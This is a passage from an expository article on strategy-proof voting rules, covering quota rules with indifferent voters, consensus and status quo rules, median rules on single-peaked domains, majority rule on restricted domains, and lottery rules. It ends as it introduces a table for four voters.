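Strategy-proofness means that if a wins at some point, it also wins at every point to the right or below. A staircase-shaped border therefore separates the points where a wins from the rest.

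All profiles with the same number s of decided voters lie on one diagonal. If the other voters remain indifferent, the rule is an ordinary quota rule for the s decided voters, so a wins if at least q(s) of them prefer it, where q(s) is a whole number from 0 to s + 1. When nobody is decided, q(0) is 0 if a wins and 1 if b wins.

Suppose one more voter takes a side. If this voter chooses a, the change must not cause a to lose, so the quota can rise by at most one. If the voter chooses b, the change must not cause a to win, so the quota cannot fall. Therefore q(s + 1) is either q(s) or q(s) + 1. Conversely, if every step satisfies this condition, no decided voter can gain by claiming to be indifferent, which we have seen is enough for strategy-proofness.

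There are two choices for q(0) and two for each of the n later quotas, which makes 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules. On the grid, the border starts at the bottom left corner and takes n + 1 steps, going right when the quota rises and up when it stays the same. Here q(0) = 1 counts as a rise from zero. For the majority rule shown above, the steps are right, up, right, up, right.

Lahiri and Pramanik use quotas of this kind in their description of the anonymous rules. In the example with 11 voters, a cannot win if fewer than two voters are decided. It needs two supporters if two to eight voters are decided, and three, four or five supporters if nine, ten or 11 are. Their description therefore lists ten quotas, while Basile and colleagues need only the three in (5, 2, 12). Listing quotas by the number of decided voters makes it easier to see how abstentions affect the result. It also shows the flaw in the referendum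 that needs a turnout of six. With five decided voters, a cannot win, so its quota is effectively six, but with six decided voters the quota falls to four.

There are eight anonymous, strategy-proof rules for two voters. In the table, each rule's description determines which alternative wins when both voters prefer the same one.

| Rule | Shortest sequence | One prefers a, one indifferent | One prefers each | Both indifferent | One prefers b, one indifferent | Efficient? |
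|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | (0) | a | a | a | a | No |
| a unless both prefer b | (1, 0) | a | a | a | a | No |
| Majority, a wins every tie | (1, 2, 0) | a | a | a | b | Yes |
| Majority, b wins only if they disagree | (2, 0) | a | b | a | b | Yes |
| Majority, a wins only if they disagree | (1, 3) | a | a | b | b | Yes |
| Majority, b wins every tie | (2, 1, 3) | a | b | b | b | Yes |
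| b unless both prefer a | (2, 3) | b | b | b | b | No |
| Always b | (3) | b | b | b | b | No |

("Only if they disagree" refers to ties, so the other alternative wins when both voters are indifferent.)

Exactly half of the rules are efficient, whatever the number of voters. If only one voter is decided, that voter must get their way, so q(1) must be 1. This fixes one of the n + 1 choices and leaves the others free, because once q(1) is 1, later quotas lie between 1 and the number of decided voters.

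### Neutrality away from ties

No rule that always picks a single winner can be neutral when voters may be indifferent. If everyone is indifferent, swapping a and b leaves every ballot unchanged, but neutrality requires the winner to change. This impossibility holds for any number of voters, odd or even, and does not depend on anonymity or strategy-proofness.

For anonymous rules, the same problem arises whenever equal numbers prefer a and b. If we require neutrality at all other profiles, a strategy-proof rule must elect whichever alternative more voters prefer. Suppose instead that more voters prefer a but b wins. By strategy-proofness, b still wins after enough voters switch from a to b to reverse the two numbers. But neutrality requires a to win at the reversed profile, which is a contradiction.

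The exact ties are the points on the grid where the same number k of voters prefer each alternative, with k ranging from 0 to ⌊n/2⌋ (n/2 rounded down). We can choose the winner at each tie separately, because moving from one tie to another increases support for both alternatives or decreases it for both, and strategy-proofness places no condition on such a pair. This leaves 2^(⌊n/2⌋+1) rules, all of which are majority rule with a tie-break that may depend on how many voters are indifferent.

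| Voters | Anonymous and strategy-proof, strict ballots | The same, with indifference | Of these, efficient | Of these, neutral except at exact ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 64 | 32 | 8 |
| 11 | 13 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 64 |

Without anonymity, a rule can be neutral at every profile except the one where all voters are indifferent. If such a rule is strategy-proof, it must be efficient. Suppose b won although some voters preferred a and the rest were indifferent. If the ballots were reversed, neutrality would require a to win with no supporters. But then a would also win at the original profile, where it has more support, which is a contradiction. The theorem of Larsson and Svensson therefore applies, with the extra condition that, for every non-empty set of decided voters, exactly one of any two opposing coalitions must win.

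The condition allows some fair rules. Suppose a rule for three voters picks the majority's choice when all of them are decided, and the decided voter's choice when only one is. If exactly two are decided and they disagree, voter 1 prevails over voter 2, voter 2 over voter 3, and voter 3 over voter 1. This rule is strategy-proof. It is also equitable, because rotating the voters never changes the result, but it isn't anonymous.

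Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou keep neutrality at every profile by allowing ties. They start from a rule for strict ballots and add a default rule, both of which must be neutral and strategy-proof. If all members of some winning coalition prefer the same alternative, that alternative wins, and otherwise the default rule determines the result.

They also adapt the method of consulting groups in turn. A group that agrees on an alternative can now decide the outcome only if every earlier group contains at least one supporter of that alternative. In their hiring panel, suppose professor 1 prefers Ann and professor 2 is indifferent. If professors 3 and 4 both prefer Ann, she wins. If they both prefer Bob, they cannot elect him, because neither professor 1 nor 2 supports him. Ann cannot win through a later group either, since neither professor 3 nor 4 supports her. The default rule, which could be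 simple majority, then decides.

This construction gives many neutral and strategy-proof rules, but Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou do not prove that it gives all of them. In April 2024, they wrote that they knew of no characterization of such rules when voters may be indifferent. The characterization derived above from Larsson and Svensson does not answer their question, because it covers only rules that always pick a single winner.

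### Groups that recruit indifferent voters

With strict ballots, a strategy-proof rule also prevents manipulation by groups. When voters may be indifferent, such a rule still prevents any group from manipulating the result so that every member gains. But a group can manipulate majority rule if some of its members gain and the others are indifferent. Suppose two of five voters prefer a, two prefer b, the fifth is indifferent, and b wins ties. A supporter of a can ask the indifferent voter to vote for a, which then wins by three to two. The supporter gains and the indifferent voter loses nothing.

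Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2012) characterized the rules that also prevent this kind of manipulation. Basile, Bhaskara Rao and Rao (2022), in *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives*, restate the result for three or more voters: one alternative must win whenever at least one voter prefers it, which gives every voter a veto over the other alternative. If nobody prefers the first alternative but someone prefers the second, the second wins. If everyone is indifferent, a default applies.

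To see why the requirement is so restrictive, suppose that voter 1 prefers a, voter 2 prefers b and everyone else is indifferent. The indifferent voters must not be able to change the winner, because voter 1 or voter 2 would gain from the change and could persuade them to misreport their preferences. So the same alternative wins whenever voter 1 prefers a and voter 2 prefers b, however the others vote.

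The same is true of every other pair of opponents. If voter 1 prefers a while voters 2 and 3 both prefer b, the pair 1 and 2 must lead to the same winner as the pair 1 and 3. We can connect all pairs of opponents through such profiles, so one alternative wins whenever the voters disagree. The rule must also be efficient. Otherwise, when some voters prefer an alternative and none oppose it, all the voters could elect it by reporting that they prefer it. If we ignore any other alternatives that voters might rank, this leaves four rules, one for each combination of the winner when voters disagree and the winner when all are indifferent. Manjunath (2012) studied the same kind of rule, which Lahiri and Pramanik call a consensus rule. With two voters, there is no third voter to connect the pairs, and all eight efficient, strategy-proof rules meet the requirement.

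A voter who doesn't care about the outcome is probably the easiest to bribe. But preventing this with a rule that lets one person overrule everyone else seems worse in most groups. It is more practical to make votes hard to buy, for example with secret ballots, and to accept that people will sometimes vote as a favour to a friend.

### Status quo rules

A status quo rule, under which b wins unless everyone prefers a, resembles a consensus rule but treats indifferent voters differently. If one voter prefers a and the others are indifferent, the consensus rule elects a while the status quo rule keeps b. Under the status quo rule, if ten voters prefer a and the eleventh is indifferent, the ten can get a elected by persuading the eleventh to support it.

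Status quo rules also satisfy a solidarity condition considered by Lahiri and Pramanik, under which a change in one voter's preference must never help some of the other voters and harm others. With three or more voters, this again means that the same alternative must win at every profile where voters disagree. If that alternative is b, the possible rules elect a only if nobody prefers b and at least t voters prefer a, where t can be any number from 1 to n. Setting t = n gives the status quo rule, and t = 1 gives a consensus rule. Under one further rule, a also wins when everyone is indifferent. Together with the corresponding rules that favour a, this makes 2n + 2 anonymous and onto rules, or 24 of 4,094 when there are 11 voters.

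Bandhu, Lahiri and Pramanik (2020), in *A characterization of status quo rules in the binary social choice model*, show that status quo rules are the only onto, strategy-proof rules that satisfy a different solidarity condition, which concerns how the other voters fare when one voter's position improves.

These results help to explain the appeal of requiring everyone's consent. But under the kind of solidarity they describe, when voters disagree, their preferences have no influence on the result. A group with a serious conflict to settle usually needs a rule whose result depends on how many people are on each side.

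### Alternatives that cannot win

Even if only a or b can win, voters may be asked to rank other alternatives. With strict ballots, how voters rank these other alternatives cannot affect the result under a strategy-proof rule. The proof of this fails when voters may be indifferent between a and b, because a voter who ranks a and b as equal gains nothing by misreporting their ranking of c, even if doing so changes the result.

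In an example by Basile and colleagues, b wins if voter 1 prefers it to a, or if voter 1 ranks a and b as equal and c above both. Otherwise, a wins. Nobody can gain by lying, because voter 2 has no influence and voter 1 gets their preferred alternative if they have one. Yet if voter 1 is indifferent between a and b, moving c from the top to the bottom of voter 1's ballot changes the winner from b to a. In an earlier example, voter 1's ranking of c can determine whether voter 2 has any influence. If voter 1 ranks a and b as equal and c below them, b wins exactly when voter 2 prefers it.

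Anonymous rules can also depend on c. A voter who is indifferent between a and b may rank c above both, below both or level with them, so there are three groups of indifferent voters. Basile and colleagues show how to compare profiles in this case. Each rule has one or more standard profiles, and a wins if the actual profile is at least as favourable to a as one of them. Any shortfall in the three indifferent groups, compared with the standard, must be matched by extra supporters of a.

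Suppose there are 11 voters and one standard profile, in which two voters prefer a and the three indifferent groups have four, zero and three members. If three voters prefer a and the groups have three, one and four members, a wins, because its one extra supporter makes up for the missing member of the first group. If four voters prefer a and the groups have one, one and two members, b wins, because a has two extra supporters but the first and third groups are short by four members in total.

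Basile and colleagues defend this dependence with the example of a community deciding what kind of school to build. The planner may allow only two options, but citizens have opinions about others, and asking for those opinions takes more of the citizens' needs into account. This defence is weak when the result depends on the answers of people who do not care which of the two schools wins. They gain nothing by answering honestly, and it is unclear why a dislike of an unavailable third school should count in favour of one of the available ones. If the extra answers reveal a real reason to prefer one option, that reason should already have affected the comparison between the two.

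### Should abstentions count?

Lahiri and Pramanik argue that efficiency is not always desirable, because under an efficient rule the decided voters determine the outcome even if almost everyone is indifferent. They think it would be better for indifferent voters to affect the outcome too. They treat both abstention and a vote for "none of the above", which Indian voters can choose, as forms of indifference.

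This argument fails if we take indifference literally. Suppose one of 11 voters prefers a and the other ten do not care which alternative wins. Electing a rather than b then benefits one voter and harms nobody, however many voters are indifferent.

The argument is more convincing if an abstention can mean something other than indifference. People may abstain because they don't understand a proposal, or because they expect it to fail and see no need to vote against it. A change may also harm people who had no chance to vote. In these cases, a very small number of supporters is weak evidence that the change is worth making, and it is reasonable to keep the status quo. The United Nations Security Council has a rule of this kind, under which a resolution needs nine votes in favour even if all the other members abstain.

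The case is much weaker for an election between two candidates, where there is usually no status quo to keep. Someone who votes for "none of the above" may reject both candidates, and electing one of them by default does not respect that choice. Holding a new election might respect it, but the rule would then have a third possible outcome.

A group that wants abstentions to count should require a minimum number of supporters rather than a minimum turnout. Suppose a wins only if it gets more votes than b and at least four votes. With 11 voters, a loses if three people support it and the rest abstain, so the rule is inefficient. But no opponent can hurt a by abstaining, because an extra vote for b never helps a reach four votes. A turnout requirement also protects the status quo against small groups of supporters, but it gives opponents a reason not to vote.

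## Restricted preferences: when more than two alternatives are manageable

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may rank the alternatives in any order. If some rankings never occur, a rule with three or more possible winners can be strategy-proof without a dictator. Many of these rules are built from two-alternative rules. The domain is the set of preferences that voters may have.

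### Single-peaked preferences and the median

Suppose the alternatives lie on a line, like temperatures, tax rates or sites along a road. A voter's preferences are single-peaked if the voter has one favourite point, the peak, and alternatives get worse as we move away from it in either direction. Someone whose ideal room temperature is 20 degrees must prefer 21 to 22 and 19 to 18, but may rank 18 and 21 either way. If three alternatives lie in the order a, b, c, single-peakedness excludes only the ballots acb and cab, which put the middle alternative last. With five alternatives, 16 of the 120 strict ballots are single-peaked.

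In 1948 Duncan Black showed that, for an odd number of voters, the median peak beats every other alternative in a majority vote, and that electing it is strategy-proof. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules in which voters report only their peaks. Every such rule that is anonymous and strategy-proof elects the median of the n voters' peaks and n + 1 points that the rule fixes in advance. Because the total, 2n + 1, is odd, the median is always a single alternative.

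Suppose three flatmates must set a thermostat between 16 and 24 degrees, and their ideal temperatures are 17, 20 and 23. The table shows what five such rules would choose.

| Fixed points | All seven values in order | Winner | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 16, 24, 24 | 16, 16, 17, 20, 23, 24, 24 | 20 | Elects the median peak |
| 16, 16, 16, 24 | 16, 16, 16, 17, 20, 23, 24 | 17 | Elects the lowest peak |
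| 16, 18, 19, 24 | 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 23, 24 | 19 | Pulls the result towards 18 and 19 |
| 18, 18, 22, 22 | 17, 18, 18, 20, 22, 22, 23 | 20 | Elects the median peak, but never goes below 18 or above 22 |
| 21, 21, 21, 21 | 17, 20, 21, 21, 21, 21, 23 | 21 | Always elects 21 |

Under the third rule, the flatmate who wants 17 finds 19 too warm. Reporting a different peak below 19 changes nothing, and reporting one above 19 can only make the room warmer. The same holds in reverse for the other two, who want more heat. A group cannot gain either, because everyone who wants a lower temperature already has a peak below the winner. Averaging the peaks would not be strategy-proof, because the flatmate who wants 23 could raise the result from 20 to 20.3 by reporting 24.

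To see why there are no other rules of this kind, suppose the line has two end points and w wins. Consider a voter whose peak is to the right of w and who reports a different peak, at or to the right of w. If the winner moved left, a voter with the new peak could gain by reporting the old one. If the winner moved right, to w′, a voter with the old peak who prefers w′ to w could gain by reporting the new one. Such voters are possible, and the rule uses only their peaks, not the rest of their preferences. So w still wins. By the same argument, we can move all the peaks to the right of w to the right end, and all those to the left of w to the left end, without changing the winner.

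Let F(j) be the winner when j voters report the left end and the other n − j report the right end. These n + 1 winners are the fixed points. F(j) cannot move right as j increases, because otherwise a voter at the left end could gain by reporting the right end.

Suppose L voters have peaks to the left of w and E have peaks exactly at w. Moving those E voters to the left end cannot move the winner to the right, so F(L + E) is at or to the left of w. So is F(j) for every larger j, which gives n + 1 − L − E fixed points at or to the left of w. Adding the L + E peaks there gives n + 1 values. By the same reasoning, n + 1 values are at or to the right of w, so w is the median. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) extends the theorem to any set of at least two points on the line, with or without end points.

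The rule is efficient exactly when at least one fixed point lies at each end. One point at each end cancels the other, so the remaining n − 1 fixed points are enough to describe an efficient rule. The first three thermostat rules are efficient, but the fourth sets 18 degrees even if all three flatmates want 17. Lederer (2025), in *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain*, adds that voters never gain by abstaining under the rules with n − 1 fixed points. Lederer also notes that no comparably simple description of the strategy-proof rules is known if voters may have several favourites.

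Asking voters only for their peaks is a limitation. Weymark shows that a strategy-proof rule on this domain depends only on the peaks exactly when its possible winners have no gaps between them. Suppose the thermostat has only two settings, 18 and 22. Someone whose ideal is 20 might prefer either, so if the rule allows both settings to win, voters must also report which one they prefer. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010) find in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* that peaks are enough if everyone always prefers the alternative closer to their ideal. The rule can then choose 18 when the median peak is below 20 and 22 when it is above.

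### Quotas on a line

Suppose the line contains only two points, a and b, so each fixed point lies at one of them. If j of the n + 1 fixed points lie at a, then a is the median exactly when at least n + 1 − j voters prefer it. This is the quota rule with k = n + 1 − j. Since j can be any integer from 0 to n + 1, we get all n + 2 quota rules.

A longer line works like a series of quota rules, one for each point x. The winner is at or to the left of x if enough peaks lie there, and each fixed point there lowers the required number by one. Under the thermostat rule with fixed points 16, 18, 19 and 24, a temperature of at most 18 needs two supporters, while a temperature of at most 19 needs only one. With peaks at 17, 20 and 23, only one flatmate wants at most 18, so the winner is 19.

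Neutrality is a much weaker condition here, because most relabellings turn some single-peaked ballots into excluded ones. With three or more alternatives, reversing the line is the only change of names that keeps every single-peaked ballot single-peaked. If we require neutrality under reversal, the fixed points must be symmetric around the middle. This allows many rules, including some for even numbers of voters. For two voters and the line a, b, c, we can elect the median of b and the two voters' peaks. If one voter submits abc and the other cba, b wins. With only two alternatives, there is no middle alternative to elect, so an even split forces us to give up anonymity or neutrality.

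A related restriction uses an order of the voters as well as of the alternatives. Preferences are single-crossing if, for any two alternatives, all the voters who prefer the one on the right are to the right of those who prefer the other. Saporiti (2008), in *Strategy-Proofness and Single-Crossing*, shows that when such a domain is as large as possible, the anonymous and strategy-proof rules that respect unanimity are median rules with n − 1 fixed points, all at the ends of the line. Each of these n rules elects the kth lowest of the voters' peaks, for some fixed k.

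### Several yes-or-no questions

A club that can admit any subset of K candidates has 2ᴷ possible results. A voter's preferences over these results are separable if whether the voter wants to admit one candidate never depends on who else is admitted. Barberà and colleagues prove that, for separable preferences, a rule is onto and strategy-proof exactly when it decides on each candidate separately, using that candidate's own family of winning coalitions.

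Without separability, voters may have a reason to lie. Suppose three people vote by majority, separately, on building a bridge and on running a ferry. Voter 1 wants the bridge but thinks having both would be a waste, and prefers the ferry alone to both. The other two support the ferry, and one of them also supports the bridge. If voter 1 votes honestly, both projects pass, but by voting against the bridge, voter 1 gets the ferry alone.

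If the rule is also anonymous, each question has a quota of yes votes between 1 and n. With five voters and three questions, this allows 5³ = 125 rules. Neutrality between questions requires the same quota for all of them, which leaves five rules. These rules can still favour one answer over the other. For example, a club that admits only candidates with unanimous support treats all candidates alike but makes admission much harder than rejection. If we also require the rule to treat yes and no alike, only majority rule remains, and only for an odd number of voters. We can't require neutrality among all eight possible results, because only 48 of their 40,320 relabellings turn every separable ballot into another separable ballot.

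Deciding questions separately can lead to a result that everyone likes less than another available one. Suppose three districts vote by majority on three local projects. Each district gains 3 from its own project and loses 1 for each of the others. Every project fails by two votes to one, so each district gets 0. If all three voted for every project, each would get 3 − 2 = 1. The rule is therefore inefficient, and a group can manipulate it even though no single voter can. Vannucci (2019) treats when strategy-proof rules also resist manipulation by groups as an open question, which matters because rules that do so give especially stable results.

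With two questions and an odd number of voters, majority rule avoids this problem. The majorities on the two questions share at least one voter, who gets both preferred answers and so cannot gain from any other result. Barberà and colleagues showed that, with three or more questions and strict preferences, the only onto rules that are both strategy-proof and efficient are dictatorships. Ju (2005), in *A Characterization of Plurality-Like Rules Based on Non-Manipulability, Restricted Efficiency, and Anonymity*, allows indifference and requires efficiency only when there are at most two questions. Together with anonymity and some consistency conditions, this weaker requirement leads to rules close to majority voting on each question, without assuming neutrality.

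### Median spaces

*The structure of strategy-proof social choice* (Nehring and Puppe, 2007) gives a more general model, with the line and the set of yes-or-no questions as special cases. We describe each alternative by its answers to a list of questions. An alternative z lies between x and y if it shares every answer on which x and y agree. A voter's preferences are single-peaked in this wider sense if the voter prefers z to y whenever z lies between their favourite and y. On a line, the questions are whether the alternative is at or to the left of each point.

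Nehring and Puppe show that strategy-proof rules on such domains decide each question by winning coalitions. These coalitions must satisfy the Intersection Property, which ensures that the chosen answers always describe an actual alternative. A neutral rule uses the same coalitions for every question and for both answers. They also prove that a neutral rule without a dictator can exist only on a median space, where any three alternatives have a median, an alternative that lies between each pair of them.

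To see why, take a neutral rule without a dictator. It has three winning coalitions such that every voter is missing from at least one of them. If instead every three winning coalitions had a common member, the overlap of any two would also win, since its complement could not, and repeating this step would eventually leave a single voter who wins alone, a dictator. Let x be the favourite of the voters missing from the first coalition, y the favourite of the remaining voters missing from the second, and z the favourite of everyone else. Whenever two of x, y and z share an answer, its supporters include one of the three coalitions. The winner must therefore have every answer shared by at least two of x, y and z, which makes it their median.

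Conversely, any two winning coalitions of a neutral rule share a voter, and that voter's favourite alternative has both of the answers the coalitions support. In a median space, if every two of the chosen answers occur together in some alternative, then some alternative has all of them.

On a line, the median of three points is the middle one. For three sets of answers to yes-or-no questions, the median is the majority answer to each question. A road network without loops is also a median space, but a ring of six towns is not, because no single town lies between 1 and 3, between 3 and 5, and between 5 and 1. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem concerns the domain in which voters may rank the alternatives in any order. With alternatives a, b and c, the questions for this domain are "is it a?", "is it b?" and "is it c?". When three voters have different favourites, the majority answers no to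 all three questions, and no alternative fits those answers.

### Single-dipped preferences

Preferences are single-dipped if there is one worst point, the dip, and alternatives get better as we move away from it in either direction. For example, people may want a nuclear plant to be as far away as possible. *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (Gallo, 2024) cites a theorem that strategy-proof rules for single-dipped preferences have at most two possible winners.

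The case of two voters and three sites, in the order a, b, c along a road, shows why. The four single-dipped ballots are abc, acb, cab and cba, and none of them puts b first. Suppose all three sites can win under a strategy-proof rule. The rule must then elect any site that both voters rank first, so b can win only when one voter ranks a first and the other ranks c first. Both must rank b second, because a voter who ranked it last could get a better result by ranking the other voter's favourite first. So b wins when voter 1 submits cba and voter 2 submits abc.

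| | Voter 2 submits abc | Voter 2 submits acb |
|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1 submits cba** | b | c |
| **Voter 1 submits cab** | a | Contradiction |

Now suppose voter 1 submits cab and voter 2 still submits abc. The winner cannot be c, since a voter with the honest ballot cba would then gain by submitting cab. It cannot be b either, since voter 1 could get a by ranking it first. So a wins, and for the same reasons c wins in the top right cell. In the last cell, voter 2 can get their favourite, a, by submitting abc, and voter 1 can get their favourite, c, by submitting cba, so a and c must both win, which is impossible.

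Strategy-proofness alone reduces this problem to two alternatives. If the rule is also anonymous and ballots are strict, the voters choose between two sites by quota.

Some facilities attract some people and repel others. A commuter may want a railway station nearby (a single-peaked preference), while someone who works from home may want it far away to avoid the noise (a single-dipped one). Gallo notes that if every voter may have either type of preference, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite result applies again. Other rules are possible if each voter's type is public and only the location of the peak or dip and the rest of the ranking are private. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) deals with these mixed domains, and Gallo describes the rules that treat voters of the same type equally.

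These rules work in two steps. First, voters with peaks report them, and we find the median of these peaks and some fixed points. A fixed point may now be a pair of neighbouring possible winners. If the median is a single site, that site wins. If it is a pair, all the voters choose between its two sites in the second step, with separate quotas for voters with peaks and voters without.

In Gallo's example, the facility can go at 1, at 4, or anywhere from 2 to 3. Three voters have peaks and three have dips. The rule takes the median of the three peaks and four fixed points, which are 1, 2 and the pair (3,4) counted twice. If the peaks are 1, 4 and 4, the seven values in order are 1, 1, 2, (3,4), (3,4), 4, 4, so the median is the pair. Site 3 then wins if at least two voters with dips prefer it to site 4, or if at least one voter of each type does. The voter whose peak is 1 prefers site 3, so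 it needs only one supporter among the voters with dips. Site 4 wins if all three voters with dips prefer it.

### Single-peaked voters and indifferent ones

*Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (De, Panda and Pramanik, 2026) lets voters on a line have either single-peaked preferences or no preference at all. It requires that no voter can gain by misreporting, and that no two voters can misreport together so that one gains and the other does not lose.

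The second requirement rules out the median, as it does majority rule between two alternatives. If one flatmate wants 17 degrees, another wants 23 and the third is indifferent, the rule selects the lower of the two median peaks, 17, but the third can raise the result to 23 as a favour to the second.

De and colleagues prove that, with at least three voters, the onto rules that meet both requirements are target rules with a default. Such a rule elects a fixed target if that target lies between the lowest and highest peaks, and otherwise elects the peak closest to it. If everyone is indifferent, the default wins. With a target of 19, the flatmates get 19 whether or not the third one helps. On a line with only two points, a target rule becomes a consensus rule, under which one alternative wins whenever anyone prefers it.

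Without the second requirement, an onto rule can again be inefficient. Suppose voter 1 chooses the temperature. If voter 1 is indifferent, the rule elects whichever of 16 and 24 voter 2 prefers, or 24 if voter 2 has no preference between them. If voter 2 wants 20 and everyone else is indifferent, the rule still elects 16 or 24.

### Majority rule on any domain

Each restriction so far has led to its own class of rules. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, instead ask which rules are possible without fixing a domain in advance. For three or more alternatives, majority rule here means electing the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote.

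They assume a continuum of voters, so that we measure support in shares rather than counting people. A domain U is any set of strict preferences, and each voter's preference may be any member of U. The rule must be efficient and anonymous, and neutral whenever the relabelled preferences remain in U. It must also meet three further conditions:

- **Independence:** the winner still wins if some losing candidates drop out. This differs from Arrow's condition of the same name, which concerns group rankings.
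- **Decisiveness:** ties are so rare that they have probability zero.
- **Strategy-proofness:** no coalition can misreport and make all its members better off.

Independence rules out vote splitting. In an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third, 35% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 25% rank Kasich, Rubio, Trump. Trump wins under plurality, but would lose to Kasich by 60% to 40% if Rubio dropped out. Kasich wins under majority rule because he beats each rival head to head.

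Dasgupta and Maskin prove that majority rule meets all these conditions on U exactly when U contains no Condorcet cycle, a set of three rankings such as xyz, yzx and zxy. They also prove that majority rule is the only rule that can meet them on U, so no rule does if U contains a cycle.

To prove this, suppose only x and y are running, and y wins although 60% prefer x. By anonymity and neutrality, if 60% prefer y instead, x must win. But then a third of y's supporters, 20% of the electorate, could pretend to prefer x. The reports would again show 60% for x, so y would win and these voters would all gain. If there are more candidates and the majority prefers x to the winner y, we remove all the candidates except x and y. By independence, y still wins, which contradicts the two-candidate result.

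The proof uses coalitions because no single voter has any weight in a continuum. Dasgupta and Maskin show that arbitrarily small coalitions are enough, which helps because one of 20% might be hard to organize. If y won when 50.5% of voters preferred x, a coalition of 1% could manipulate the rule in the same way, so x must win at 50.5%. If x then lost at 51.5%, 1% of voters who prefer x could pretend to prefer y, which would bring x's reported support back to 50.5% and make x win. Repeating this step shows that x must win with any larger majority. They add that with a finite number of voters, ordinary strategy-proofness would be enough for the uniqueness result.

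Moulin's theorem allows many more rules because it does not require full neutrality or independence. For example, on a line, electing the lowest peak is anonymous and strategy-proof. But if only two candidates run, the one on the left wins unless every voter prefers the one on the right.

### Profiles with a Condorcet winner

Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming anonymity, neutrality or independence. They restrict whole profiles instead of individual preferences, allowing every profile of strict ballots that has a Condorcet winner. They prove that, with an odd number of voters (at least three) and a finite set of at least three alternatives, majority rule is the only onto, strategy-proof rule without a dictator. They consider only misreports by individuals.

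Their domain is much larger than any single-peaked one, so most of Moulin's rules are not strategy-proof on it. Suppose the alternatives lie in the order a, b, c, and the rule elects the leftmost favourite. Two voters rank b first, and the third's true ranking is cab, which is not single-peaked on this line. The rule elects b, but if the third voter submits abc instead, it elects a, which that voter prefers. Both profiles belong to the domain because two of the three voters rank b first.

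Majority rule is strategy-proof within this domain. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner and every member of a coalition prefers y to x. They already support y against x, so changing their ballots cannot make y beat x. If there is still a Condorcet winner after the change, it cannot be y.

Campbell and Kelly's theorem depends on the number of voters. With two voters, a profile has a Condorcet winner only if both have the same favourite, so neither can report a different favourite without leaving the domain. Any rule that assigns a fixed winner to each shared favourite is therefore strategy-proof, even if that winner is a different alternative. Campbell and Kelly left open whether their theorem holds for larger even numbers of voters, but they proved a version that also requires that no pair of voters can manipulate.

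The domain is also awkward because whether a ballot is allowed depends on the other ballots, so voters cannot know whether theirs is allowed without knowing how everyone else will vote. Campbell and Kelly acknowledge this but reply that single-peaked domains have a similar problem, since a voter has to know the order of the alternatives that defines the domain.

### How realistic are the restrictions?

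Single-peaked preferences are plausible when a group chooses a quantity, but a parent who would use state schools only if they were very good might prefer high spending to low, and low to something in between. For elections, Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that voters may rank candidates by their distance on a left-right scale. Cycles are also impossible if, among any three candidates, there is one whom nobody ranks second, as with Trump in the primary example. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a study of the American Psychological Association's presidential elections, which found "virtually no trace of a Condorcet paradox".

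This evidence does not settle whether majority rule is safe from manipulation, because voters can submit ballots that form a cycle even if their honest preferences never do. Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume voters in a presidential election cannot do this. They therefore extend majority rule to cases without a Condorcet winner by drawing a winner at random from the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates whose members each beat everyone outside it. They prove that this extended rule still meets their conditions on any domain without cycles, even if voters may submit any ranking.

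But Dasgupta and Maskin count a manipulation as successful only if no member of the coalition could end up with a worse result than before. Suppose 35% of voters submit abc, 33% bca and 32% cba. These preferences are single-peaked, and b is the Condorcet winner. If the last group submits cab instead, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Each candidate now has a one-third chance of winning. If members of the group value c at 10, b at 1 and a at 0, their expected value rises from 1 to about 3.7. Dasgupta and Maskin do not count this as a gain because a might win, but a voter who strongly prefers c and cares little about the difference between a and b would gladly take the risk.

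This seems to be the strongest objection to relying on restricted domains. More than 15% of the electorate must coordinate for the manipulation to work, so it may be rare in a large election, but a committee of seven could do it more easily.

A median rule handles this objection well, because voters report only a point on the line and cannot submit a ballot outside the domain. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of a public good for which everyone pays an equal share of the cost. Each person names a level, and the group adopts the median. Honest reporting is then best for anyone with single-peaked preferences, even if others lie or have preferences that are not single-peaked. A group choosing a quantity can therefore use a median rule without being sure that everyone's preferences are single-peaked. A group choosing among job applicants or candidates with no natural order does not have this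 protection.

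## Lotteries, sets of winners and rankings as outcomes

A group that can't rely on such restrictions can instead drop the requirement that the outcome be a single alternative. Its rule could assign each alternative a probability of winning, return a set of winners, or rank all the alternatives.

### Lotteries over two alternatives

A lottery rule gives each alternative a probability of winning at every profile. With two alternatives and strict ballots, a voter who prefers a simply wants a's probability to be as high as possible. A lottery rule is therefore strategy-proof exactly when an extra supporter never lowers an alternative's probability. If the rule is also anonymous, a's probability depends only on the number k of voters who support it, so we can write it as p(k). The anonymous, strategy-proof lottery rules are the sequences of probabilities with

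p(0) ≤ p(1) ≤ … ≤ p(n)

Each of these rules is a random mixture of quota rules. A group can carry it out by drawing a number u at random between 0 and 1 before the count and letting a win if p(k) is at least u. Since p(k) never falls as k rises, a wins exactly when k reaches some quota, which depends on u. The quota is 0 with probability p(0), n + 1 with probability 1 − p(n), and any number j in between with probability p(j) − p(j − 1).

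Neutrality requires p(k) + p(n − k) = 1, because exchanging a and b changes the number of a's supporters from k to n − k. If n is even and the voters split equally, then p(n/2) = 1/2, so a coin toss decides. With a lottery, a group can therefore resolve an even split without treating voters or alternatives unequally.

Majority rule with a coin toss for ties is one such rule. Another is random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice. The table compares them for four voters.

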